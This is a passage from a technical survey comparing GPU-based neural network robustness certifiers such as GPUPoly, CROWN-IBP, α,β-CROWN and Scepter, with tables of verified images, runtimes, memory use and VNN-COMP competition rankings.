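| CIFAR10 IBP-large 2/255 | 230K | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 7,082 | 5,450 | 5,588 | 0.82 ms | 12.3 ms |
| CIFAR10 IBP-large 8/255 | 230K | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 0.27 ms | 3.83 ms |

On the three normally trained networks, GPUPoly verified 20,695 of 25,352 candidates (82%), while CROWN-IBP verified none. The interval ranges that CROWN-IBP uses for hidden neurons are too loose on such networks for any of its proofs to succeed.

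On the seven provably trained networks, GPUPoly verified 8,863 more images than CROWN-IBP. Almost all of these, 8,710 images, came from the three DiffAI networks and IBP-large 0.2. On the other three networks, CROWN-IBP verified 18,071 images and GPUPoly only 153 more. CROWN-IBP training had already fitted these networks' weights to CROWN-IBP's own bounds, which left little for a more precise certifier to add. IBP-large 0.2 is probably an exception because it was tested at ε = 0.258, a larger radius than the 0.2 its name suggests it was trained for.

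CROWN-IBP was 2 to 48 times faster than GPUPoly on the provably trained networks, by the table's medians (the paper gives a maximum of 45). On the three networks where GPUPoly added little, CROWN-IBP took about a fifteenth of the time. However, CROWN-IBP's proofs are not sound under floating-point arithmetic.

### Residual networks

For the residual networks, Müller and colleagues used the first 1,000 CIFAR10 test images. The GPUPoly column gives verified images out of all candidates.

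| Training | Network | Neurons | ε | GPUPoly verified | GPUPoly time | CROWN-IBP verified | CROWN-IBP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNetTiny | 311K | 1/500 | 651 of 768 | 11.7 s | 0 | 5.3 s |
| PGD | ResNet18 | 558K | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s | 0 | 60 s |
| DiffAI | ResNetTiny | 311K | 8/255 | 244 of 371 | 4.03 ms | 203 | 5 s |
| DiffAI | SkipNet18 | 558K | 8/255 | 260 of 321 | 16.5 ms | 114 | 40 s |
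| DiffAI | ResNet18 | 558K | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms | 138 | 26 s |
| DiffAI | ResNet34 | 967K | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms | 126 | 59 s |

GPUPoly verified 1,299 images on the two PGD-trained networks, where CROWN-IBP again proved nothing, and 420 more than CROWN-IBP on the four DiffAI networks.

The CROWN-IBP times in this table are not a fair baseline. The public implementation did not support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own, without batching and many of the other optimisations. Their version took 5 seconds per image on ResNetTiny, whereas the public implementation took less than a millisecond on ConvLarge, which has about three quarters as many neurons. GPUPoly's apparent 1,700-fold speed advantage on ResNet34 is therefore weak evidence about the methods themselves. The verified counts are more reliable, because the new implementation is as precise as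 the original.

The size of GPUPoly's lead on DiffAI networks also depends on the competitor. In the 2020 version of the paper, Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with HBox, a faster certifier based on a simplified zonotope. On the DiffAI-trained residual networks, GPUPoly proved only 40 more properties than HBox, and its largest gain was 11, on ResNet34. That version of GPUPoly stopped most back-substitutions early on these networks, so it may have proved less than the 2021 version would have. A precise certifier seems to matter most on networks not trained for certification, such as the two PGD-trained ones, where GPUPoly proved 646 of 810 properties and HBox proved none.

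Müller and colleagues report no attack results, so it is unclear how many of the 127 undecided ResNet34 candidates are robust. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab reports attack-based limits on the number of robust images for PRIMA, the slower multi-neuron certifier, which uses GPUPoly for its first pass on convolutional networks. Each row covers the first 1,000 test images.

| Network | ε | Candidates | Possibly robust after attack | Verified | Time per image |
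|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 804 | 775 | 15 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig, PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 613 | 483 | 176 s |
| CIFAR10 ResNet, provable training | 8/255 | 289 | 253 | 249 | 64 s |

On the provably trained residual network, the combination left only four images undecided. The result on the PGD-trained ConvBig is notable because it used a radius of 2/255, about four times the radius GPUPoly used on the PGD-trained residual networks.

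### How training changes the runtime

On the same graphics card, GPUPoly took 16.9 ms per image on a ResNet18 trained with DiffAI and 397 seconds on one trained with PGD, over 23,000 times as long. The PGD-trained network took longer even though its radius was 1/500, about a sixteenth of the 8/255 used for the DiffAI-trained network, and a smaller radius normally leaves fewer neurons unstable.

The difference comes from early termination. For most images, it leaves few neurons to back-substitute in a DiffAI network, but Müller and colleagues note on their poster that it saves almost no work on PGD-trained networks.

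By a rough estimate, a typical DiffAI run, which takes 16.9 ms, has time to back-substitute only about 24 neurons, even before counting the interval passes. This assumes that the 397 seconds for the PGD-trained network cover all 558,000 of its neurons, or about 0.7 ms per neuron on average. The real number may be higher, because GPUPoly drops many rows partway and neurons near the input need fewer steps.

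Without early termination, runtime grows quickly with network size. ResNet18 has 1.8 times as many neurons as ResNetTiny and 18 layers instead of 12, but GPUPoly took 34 times as long on it when both networks were trained with PGD. The n²N³ formula for back-substitution predicts only a factor of about four when applied to the average layer width. Depth probably accounts for part of the excess, since the blocks of coefficients GPUPoly stores for each neuron grow as it works back through more layers.

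At the median runtime, checking the 823 candidates on the PGD-trained ResNet18 would take about 91 hours on one V100. The proofs cover only changes of up to about half a brightness step. The SRI Lab lists a PGD training radius of 0.0313 (8/255) for ResNetTiny, so Müller and colleagues certified that network at about a sixteenth of its training radius.

### What the 34.5 ms figure means

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, GPUPoly can prove the robustness of a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 ms. This is the median for the DiffAI-trained ResNet34, and many images took far longer. Runtimes on provably trained networks have a long tail because early termination occasionally fails, and GPUPoly then has to do much more back-substitution. The runtime plots extend to about 16 seconds for ResNet34 (more than 450 times the median), about 14 seconds for SkipNet18, and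 about 7 seconds for the DiffAI-trained ResNet18.

The mean runtime matters more than the median to someone certifying a whole test set, but Müller and colleagues do not report it. A few slow images can raise it far above the median. If 5% of images took ten seconds each, for example, the mean would be at least half a second, about 15 times the median. On the PGD-trained networks, by contrast, runtimes are roughly normally distributed, so the median is close to the mean. ResNet18 runs took about 300 to 500 seconds.

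Earlier descriptions of the work give much longer times for a 34-layer network of this size. In July 2020, Müller and colleagues reported about one minute. The abstracts in the 2021 conference proceedings and for the April 2021 talk both give about 22 seconds, and the May 2021 version gives 34.5 ms. The 2020 version had no early termination, which explains at least part of the improvement. The abstracts don't specify whether each figure is a mean, a median or a single run.

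ResNet34 also classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly, so GPUPoly proved that 23% of all images were classified correctly and robustly. Among networks trained without provable training, the largest on which GPUPoly proved much were smaller. They were the PGD-trained ResNet18, with 558,000 neurons, and the normally trained ConvSuper, with 88,000. The evaluation includes no normally trained residual network and no PGD-trained ResNet34.

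### How much faster than DeepPoly?

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the CPU version of DeepPoly on six networks, using the first 500 test images. Both certifiers verified the same number of images on each network. The last column shows DeepPoly's median runtime divided by GPUPoly's.

| Network | Training | Candidates | Verified by each | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
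| MNIST 6×500 | Normal | 493 | 334 | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 916 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 487 | 441 | 12 s | 0.537 ms | 22,300 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | Normal | 495 | 428 | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR10 6×500 | Normal | 282 | 219 | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 226 | 127 | 38 s | 0.730 ms | 52,100 |
| CIFAR10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 232 | 138 | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,100 |

The ratio for ConvLarge matches the paper's claim of a speedup of up to 68,000 times on DiffAI networks. For normally trained networks, the medians imply a speedup of roughly 900 to 1,900 times, but the paper gives a maximum of 250 times for these networks and a minimum of 190 times overall.

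On all three normally trained networks, every run in the paper's plots of individual runtimes is slower than the median in the table, which suggests where the lower figures came from.

| Network | Median in the table | Range in the plot | Speedup implied by the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | 9.06 ms | 40–120 ms | 70–210 |
| CIFAR10 6×500 | 8.04 ms | 40–65 ms | 230–375 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 266 ms | 500–1,100 ms | 250–540 |

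The tables and plots must therefore come from different runs. Most likely, the authors made GPUPoly faster and updated the tables, but left some of the text and plots unchanged. The text also makes GPUPoly look slower than the tables do in the comparison with CROWN-IBP. The paper says CROWN-IBP is over 2,000 times faster on normally trained networks, while the medians give at most 890 times. On the PGD-trained residual networks, the plots and tables agree.

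The ratio of medians also overstates the speedup over a whole test set for a DiffAI network, because GPUPoly's slow runs do not affect its median. For ConvLarge, the slowest plotted runs take about 140 ms. Even if every image took that long, GPUPoly would be about 2,200 times faster than DeepPoly's median of 309 seconds. The speedup over all images is therefore probably between 2,200 and 68,000 times.

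DeepPoly does not seem to have been unusually slow in this comparison. Its median was 12 seconds on an MNIST ConvBig at ε = 0.3, while the SRI Lab lists an average of 88 seconds for a network of the same name at the same radius on the same type of processor, though the weights probably differ. No CPU times exist for the residual networks. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* reports an attempt to measure them, but DeepPoly was inconclusive within the time limit on networks of 18 and 34 layers.

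### GPUPoly in double and single precision

GPUPoly can calculate in double precision (64-bit) or single precision (32-bit). In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both on five fully connected image classifiers, at L∞ radii from 0.0025 to 0.0107. Murray had trained or selected these networks for a different kind of certifier, which bounds how fast a network's output can change. The table gives percentages of all test images and mean times on an Nvidia A10 graphics card.

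| Dataset | Correctly classified | Verified, double precision | Verified, single precision | Time, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 104 ms |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 49.4% | 0.02% | 231 ms |
| CIFAR10 | 57.7% | 41.3% | 0.02% | 195 ms |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 83.1% | 74.5% | 0% | 163 ms |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 83.6% | 54.5% | 0% | 631 ms |

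In double precision, GPUPoly lost no proofs by accounting for rounding. In single precision, it proved almost nothing on four of the five networks, because each operation widens the interval coefficients slightly and the widening builds up during back-substitution.

This matters because GPUPoly's proofs apply to a network that runs in the same precision as the certifier, and neural networks commonly run in single precision. Murray also modified the double-precision version to account for single-precision rounding in the network's multiplications but not its additions. Although ignoring rounding in additions makes verification easier, this version verified only 17.5% on Fashion MNIST, 3.0% on CIFAR10, and 52.1% and 0.7% on the two EMNIST networks. It verified 96.7% on MNIST.

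Müller and colleagues do not say which precision they used for their tables. GPUPoly evidently lost few or no proofs to rounding on the GPU on the six networks where it matched DeepPoly's counts. Murray's runtimes do not show whether the faster tables or the slower plots are more typical, because they come from different networks and a different graphics card.

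## What stops GPU certifiers from scaling further?

GPU certifiers are limited by memory and by unstable neurons. Bigger cards, additional cards and better software can all ease the memory limit. When one pass through the network fails to prove a property, a certifier can only continue by splitting unstable neurons into cases. Each further split can double the number of cases, so faster hardware helps very little.

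GPUPoly's scaling is limited only by memory, because it makes one pass and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. The main alternative, α,β-CROWN, keeps splitting the problem until it has an answer or runs out of time, so it is limited by both memory and time.

### α,β-CROWN and its library

α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library built on PyTorch. The library treats a network as a graph of operations and has a bounding rule for each kind of operation, which is why it can handle so many architectures.

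In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN in three stages. An attack program first searched for a counterexample, then auto_LiRPA tried to prove the property without splitting. Branch and bound, which uses splitting, ran only if both failed.

Older branch-and-bound certifiers solved a linear program for every case. Xu and colleagues replaced most of these programs with back-substitution, which a GPU can do for many cases at once. However, a case may require a combination of active and inactive neurons that no input can produce. A linear program can detect this contradiction, but simple back-substitution can miss it, which would make the search incomplete. Xu and colleagues therefore kept a small number of linear programs.

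### A β-CROWN step by hand

Back-substitution also needs a way to use the information that a split provides. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds this information through a multiplier, β. The small network shows how it works. With slope 1 at the ties, CROWN could prove only that x₁₁ − x₁₂ ≥ 2x₁ + 1, which can be as low as −1. The ReLU after x₇ was unstable, with a computed range of [−2, 3]. Splitting it goes as follows:

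1. In the "off" case, x₇ ≤ 0 and x₉ = 0. The difference x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + 1 is exactly 1, which proves this case.
2. In the "on" case, x₇ ≥ 0 and x₉ = x₇, so the difference is x₇ + 1. Back-substitution still gives 2x₁ + 1 ≥ −1, because it allows x₇ to be −2, which this case rules out.
3. To use the condition x₇ ≥ 0, subtract βx₇ for some β ≥ 0. This can only lower the expression, so a lower bound on x₇ + 1 − βx₇ is also a lower bound on the difference.
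4. For β between 0 and 1, back-substitution now gives (1 − β)x₇ + 1 ≥ 2(1 − β)x₁ + 1 ≥ 2β − 1. This is −1 at β = 0 and 1 at β = 1.

Both cases now have a lower bound of 1, so the property holds. Better slopes would also have proved it without a split. If a case requires a neuron to be negative, the certifier adds β times the neuron's value instead. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the certifier can improve the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

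The cases share the same weights and differ only in which neurons they fix, so the certifier can batch them like images and bound them all in one pass. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, auto_LiRPA can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases per pass.

To keep each pass short, existing programs such as α,β-CROWN normally compute the ranges of the hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuse them in every case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) explains that β-CROWN could update these ranges in every case, but this would take much more computation because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. With reused ranges, each case needs only a back-substitution from the output, but the neurons that are still unstable keep their original, loose relaxations.

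### GPUPoly and auto_LiRPA on the same card

auto_LiRPA avoids many of the memory failures that Müller and colleagues saw with CROWN on PyTorch, because it stores convolutional coefficients in small patches. These do a similar job to GPUPoly's dependence sets.

In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran both programs and their own system, Scepter, on an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. (The first author is Avaljot Singh. Gagandeep Singh, who led the work on DeepZ and DeepPoly, is a co-author.) The table gives the time per image for the full DeepPoly analysis, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run.

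| Network | Neurons | GPUPoly | auto_LiRPA | Scepter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500, normal | 3,000 | 2.3 ms | 4.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 48K | 62 ms | 45 ms | 12 ms |
| CIFAR10 ResNetTiny, PGD | 312K | 3.8 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| CIFAR10 ResNet18, PGD | 558K | 99 s | 14.7 s | 8.4 s |
| CIFAR10 ResNet34, DiffAI | 968K | 492 s | did not finish | 45 s |
| CIFAR10 ResNet50, PGD | 2.9M | did not finish | did not finish | 190 s |
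| ImageNet VGG-16 | 13.6M | did not finish | did not finish | 909 s |

GPUPoly was about twice as fast as auto_LiRPA on the fully connected network, even though it handles one image at a time and auto_LiRPA handled a batch of 100. On ResNet18, auto_LiRPA was nearly seven times as fast, but only GPUPoly finished ResNet34. GPUPoly's interval coefficients probably explain part of its slowness. auto_LiRPA uses ordinary rounded numbers instead, so its bounds are not floating-point sound.

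These runs did not use early termination, which skips neurons already known to be stable. With it, GPUPoly took 0.41 seconds on ResNet34. It also finished ResNet50 in 664 seconds, and that network has three times as many neurons as any in GPUPoly's 2021 evaluation. auto_LiRPA also has early termination but did not finish ResNet50. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

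Scepter gains its speed by doing part of the work in advance. The network's architecture alone determines which coefficients can be nonzero and which array operations the analysis needs. Most certifiers recompute this on the CPU during every run, while the GPU sits idle. Scepter computes it once and generates a program for that architecture, which it can reuse for other weights, images and radii. In the DeepPoly runs, auto_LiRPA copied data from the GPU to the CPU a median of 281 times per batch, compared with a median of zero for Scepter. Scepter also needed about 30% less memory than auto_LiRPA because it processes independent groups of neurons separately and frees large arrays early. Avaljot Singh and colleagues prove that the generated program gives the same bounds as the original analysis, but only for exact arithmetic.

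In the same experiments, DeepZ was slower than DeepPoly, whereas older CPU results had it 3 to 10 times faster on large convolutional networks. With Scepter, DeepZ took 67 ms on the MNIST ConvSuper and DeepPoly took 39 ms. On the DiffAI-trained ResNet18, DeepZ took 21 seconds and DeepPoly took 8, and DeepZ did not finish ResNet34. The likely reason is the growing number of noise symbols.

A certifier can finish its analysis without proving anything useful. The tables list runtimes but not how many images were certified, and the radii were tiny. On the PGD-trained networks, the radius was 0.00004, about a hundredth of one brightness step.

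### What fills the memory

A layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs has about 1.07 billion weights, which take 4.3 GB of memory in single precision. Back-substitution also has to store coefficient matrices. For a batch of 2,048 images and a single output, one coefficient per neuron and image takes another 2.1 GB at this layer, and the program needs several arrays of that size at once. If the certifier optimises its slopes, it also has to store a separate slope for every combination of neuron, bounded quantity and case in the batch.

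Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to spread this load over two 48 GB Nvidia A40 cards by adapting two methods for training large models.

*Tensor parallelism* splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices across GPUs, taking layers in pairs. Each of two GPUs computes half of the neurons in the first layer of a pair and uses them to compute a partial result for the second layer. The GPUs then add their partial results. On a network with a 262,144-neuron layer, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB.

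To reduce communication, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed the ranges of the ReLUs inside a pair by interval propagation, which can loosen the bounds. The bounds matched the single-card result to about seven decimal places with one split pair, but were too loose to prove much with three on the six-layer network described earlier. The method is therefore impractical for deep networks.

*Fully sharded data parallelism* splits only the stored weights. Each of the two cards keeps half of every weight matrix, receives the other half just before processing a layer, and deletes that half afterwards. Both cards do the same arithmetic as a single card would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

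Peak memory fell by 34% on four-layer networks of width 4,096 and 8,192, and by 39% on an eight-layer network of width 4,096. Splitting the weights can explain only a small part of this. Four matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 weights take about 1.1 GB in single precision, so moving half of them to another card frees about 0.5 GB, but peak memory on that network fell by 5 GB, from 14.8 to 9.8 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to extra buffers and other overheads in the single-card program, which their version partly avoids. A better single-card program might therefore achieve much of the same saving. On networks up to 1,024 neurons wide, the method saved little or no memory.

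Neither kind of weight-splitting addresses the largest use of memory in branch and bound. On an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Splitting the weights slightly raised peak memory, because the cards need buffers to exchange them:

| Cases per batch | Cases after ten rounds | One card | Two cards, memory on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
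| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

Each additional case in the batch took about 0.37 MB of memory. Smaller batches use less memory but require more passes to process the same number of cases.

On larger networks, storing the slopes severely limits the batch size. If each of ResNet18's 558,000 neurons needed one slope for each of the nine label differences, a single case would take 20 MB and a batch of 4,096 would take 82 GB, slightly more than an A100 holds. Stable neurons don't need slopes, so a real batch would take less, but optimising the hidden neurons' ranges as well would require additional slopes.

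Vorobyov and Ilyushin found the same imbalance on a convolutional network for CIFAR-100, which had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Splitting the weights again raised peak memory slightly, from 4,611 to 4,642 MB. They present this run as the first complete verification of a convolutional competition network with split weights. But the certifier proved the property from its initial bounds without branching, so the run does not test branch and bound at this size. A medium-sized network from the same family went through five rounds of branching, and splitting its weights saved 3% of memory.

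The study used only two GPUs, and its tables report memory use but not runtimes. It suggests splitting the slopes across GPUs next. That should be easier than splitting the coefficient matrices, because each case has its own slopes and different GPUs could handle different cases.

### Faster bounds from better software

Some recent work makes each pass faster without changing the relaxations. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ version of α-CROWN, the method that optimises slopes. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on an A100, using 2,005 problems from 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets of a 2025 competition. Both programs ran 20 rounds of slope optimisation and finished every problem.

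Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA on all 11 sets, usually by a factor of 2 to 3.5. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have up to 3.8 million parameters, Luna took 13 seconds per problem and auto_LiRPA took 25, and their bounds were equally wide on average. On the other sets, the average widths differed by at most a few percent, except on one set of controller networks, where Luna's bounds were 10% tighter.

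Start-up time accounts for much of the difference on small problems. On networks where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA needed 4.8 seconds, mostly to load Python and PyTorch. A certifier that processes thousands of cases in one run has this delay only once. Luna doesn't split cases itself, and LeCates and Wu are still working on connecting it to a complete certifier.

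Luna stores many slopes because the best slope for a neuron depends on what the certifier is bounding. It keeps a separate set for every layer from which it starts a back-substitution, and separate sets for lower and upper bounds. It saves some memory by creating slopes only for unstable neurons.

Batching has also sped up zonotope certifiers. In *Accelerating the Static Analysis of Neural Networks by Batch Representation*, Berthelot, Ioualalen and Martel (2025) process affine forms in batches. This works because the noise symbols are independent, so their coefficients can pass through a layer separately. GPUs and CPU clusters then cut computing time by about 80%.

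Faster bounds matter most when a network has few inputs, because then splitting the input region works well. Avaljot Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. With 25 seconds per property, the procedure solved all 80 with Scepter and 12 with auto_LiRPA. On 36 safety problems for other control systems, with 100 seconds each, it solved 33 with Scepter and 32 with auto_LiRPA.

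### Why speed cannot keep up with unstable neurons

Scepter processed a median of 6.3 million regions per second on the quadrotor problems, or about 157 million in 25 seconds, which is roughly the number of on/off combinations of 27 ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with only three hidden layers that has 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. If a proof required checking every combination, a GPU a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

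Most searches stay far below this worst case because the certifier proves many branches after a few splits. The number of remaining branches depends on which neurons it splits and how tight the bounds are in each branch.

Lookahead branching tries to choose better splits. α,β-CROWN's standard rule shortlists some unstable neurons, tries a split on each one and picks the most promising. Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead instead, for the first five rounds of branching, and then return to the standard rule. A good split should make progress on both sides. In Marabou, a certifier that runs on CPUs, they score a split that stabilises a neurons on one side and b on the other as

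a × b / (a + b + 1)

A 5–5 split scores 2.3 and a 9–1 split only 0.8, although both stabilise ten neurons.

Lookahead cut α,β-CROWN's time on problems that needed branching by an average of 15% to 24%, depending on the network. But α,β-CROWN solved only two more problems with it, 619 instead of 617 out of 1,072. The gains in Marabou were larger but varied more. With one of Marabou's two existing rules, the number solved rose from 30 to 47 of 235 on one benchmark but fell slightly on some MNIST networks.

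*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) searches for the input that comes closest to violating the property, records which neurons are active there, and favours splits that fit this pattern. It reports that β-CROWN's bounds then tighten faster than with the standard splitting rule.

Clip-and-Verify tightens the bounds within each case by using the restriction that a split places on the inputs. Suppose a case in the small network requires x₃ = x₁ + x₂ to be at most 0. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input square to the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs, much as CORA's refinement does. Here the box cannot shrink, since x₁ can still be 1 if x₂ is −1. *Complete clipping* applies the constraint to each neuron's stored linear bound, again through a multiplier. DeepPoly's bound x₁₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 has a maximum of 5.5 on the full square. Subtracting 0.5(x₁ + x₂), which cannot be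 positive in this case, leaves 0.5x₁ + 4, so x₁₁ is at most 4.5.

For one constraint, the certifier can find the best multiplier exactly by sorting the values at which a coefficient changes sign. For several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU. A commercial linear-programming solver that stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds.

The table shows the effect on three benchmarks with few inputs. Times are totals over the verified properties.

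| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping | Verified without and with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control) | 142.3M | 92.4M, 99 s | 5.3M, 84 s | 40, 40 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2M | 3.1M, 151 s | 1.5M, 169 s | 138, 139 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4M | 2.7M, 1,194 s | 2.1M, 2,846 s | 194, 194 |

Complete clipping removed up to 96% of the cases but made each case slower to process. On two of the three benchmarks, relaxed clipping was faster overall, and clipping added only one verified property in total. Clipping made more difference on a harder quadrotor control problem, which α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without it. With complete clipping, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 22 hours but still had to process 1.1 billion cases.

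On image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues combined clipping with β-CROWN and with the BICCOS verifier. Each benchmark has 200 properties, and the last column gives the maximum number of properties that could be true.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

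The best combination left 37 of the possibly true CIFAR-100 properties undecided. Avaljot Singh and colleagues list CIFAR-100 networks from this benchmark family with 55,000 to 287,000 neurons. Their full DeepPoly analysis of these networks takes at most 2.7 seconds per image with auto_LiRPA on an A100.

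## How do the certifiers rank in independent tests, and have their proofs been wrong?

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, won VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, in both 2025 and 2026. In the main track of the 2026 edition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon on 24 July, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck solved 3,108, and the zonotope certifier PyRAT solved 2,679.

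Some proofs have been wrong. In the official 2025 scores, two tools received credit for a total of 30 proofs of properties that were deliberately made false.

### How the competition works

The organisers run every tool themselves. Each problem consists of a network and a property, both in standard file formats, and a time limit. Each team picks one of several rented machines of equal cost. The main choices are a machine with a 24 GB Nvidia A10G GPU and one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

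A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark (a set of related problems) so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the scaled scores. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks.

Neither edition gave a bonus for speed. On the first ACAS Xu property in the 2026 results, PyRAT took 2.1 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 2.4 and NNV took 98, and each got ten points.

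*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen in 2026. The last three columns give results from the 2026 main track.

| Tool | Main method | 2025 place | 2026 place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | 1 (GPU) | 1 (GPU) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
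| Vibecheck | Zonotopes, linear bounds and others | – | 2 (GPU) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 3 (CPU) | 3 (GPU) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic-solver search with bounds for each case | 2 (GPU) | 4 (GPU) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 (GPU) | 5 (GPU) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 4 (GPU) | 6 (GPU) | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | Linear bounds | – | 7 (GPU) | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
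| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | – | 8 (GPU) | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | – | 9 (CPU) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | Abstraction with branch and bound | – | 10 (GPU) | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6 (CPU) | 11 (CPU) | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 7 (CPU) | 12 (CPU) | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | Intervals | – | 13 (GPU) | 254 | 0 | 955 |

NNV ran on a GPU machine, but only one of its methods uses the GPU, and that method gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as true, without proof, if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition counts them as proofs unless another tool refutes them.

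"Wrong answers" also include counterexamples that fail the organisers' check. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, which probably explains most of the 955 wrong answers.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds on image classifiers

The table compares two zonotope tools with three linear-bound tools on four image benchmarks from 2026. Each cell gives proofs plus counterexamples.

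| Benchmark | Problems | Parameters | PyRAT | CORA | Bright | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 2.5–3.8M | 88 + 31 | none | 89 + 33 | 0 + 33 | 127 + 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 3.6M | 75 + 35 | none | 104 + 36 | 0 + 35 | 139 + 38 |
| CORA | 180 | 0.6–1.1M | 24 + 126 | 21 + 119 | 23 + 126 | 21 + 126 | 25 + 127 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 138M | 15 + 0 | not entered | not entered | none | 18 + 0 |

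α,β-CROWN, the linear-bound winner, is well ahead on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but its relaxation can't be the whole reason. Bright uses the same bounds but not the cutting planes (extra linear constraints), and it proved almost exactly as many CIFAR-100 properties as PyRAT. The choice of problems also matters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks, trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN, and removed the properties that plain CROWN could already prove. SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, proved nothing on either benchmark. The other tools needed splitting or a different method to prove properties.

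The CORA benchmark consists of fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on three image collections. Its developers limited each problem to about 30 seconds to reward speed. All the tools in the table did about equally well on it. Of the 180 properties, 127 are false, so at most 53 could be true. α,β-CROWN proved 25 of these, and SuperSimple proved 21 without splitting, so splitting added very little in the time available.

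VGG16 has by far the most parameters, and its results are the easiest to misread because its properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, most neurons' values vary little, and few ReLUs are likely to be unstable. In 2025, nnenum solved 15 of the 18 VGG16 problems on a CPU, but α,β-CROWN timed out on a VGG-16 network in the Scepter experiments described earlier.

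The competition's vision transformers are small. They have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the larger CIFAR-100 network. At a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR10, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties and PyRAT proved 70. These results don't show that certifiers can handle transformers of a useful size.

Small networks can also be hard for some certifiers to verify. One control benchmark uses a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of its 80 properties, and PyRAT proved none.

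### A benchmark built from recent certified training

A 2026 benchmark gives a better idea of what certifiers can do on networks that someone might use in practice. Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers with a recent provable training method, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Correctly classified | Certified | Timed out |
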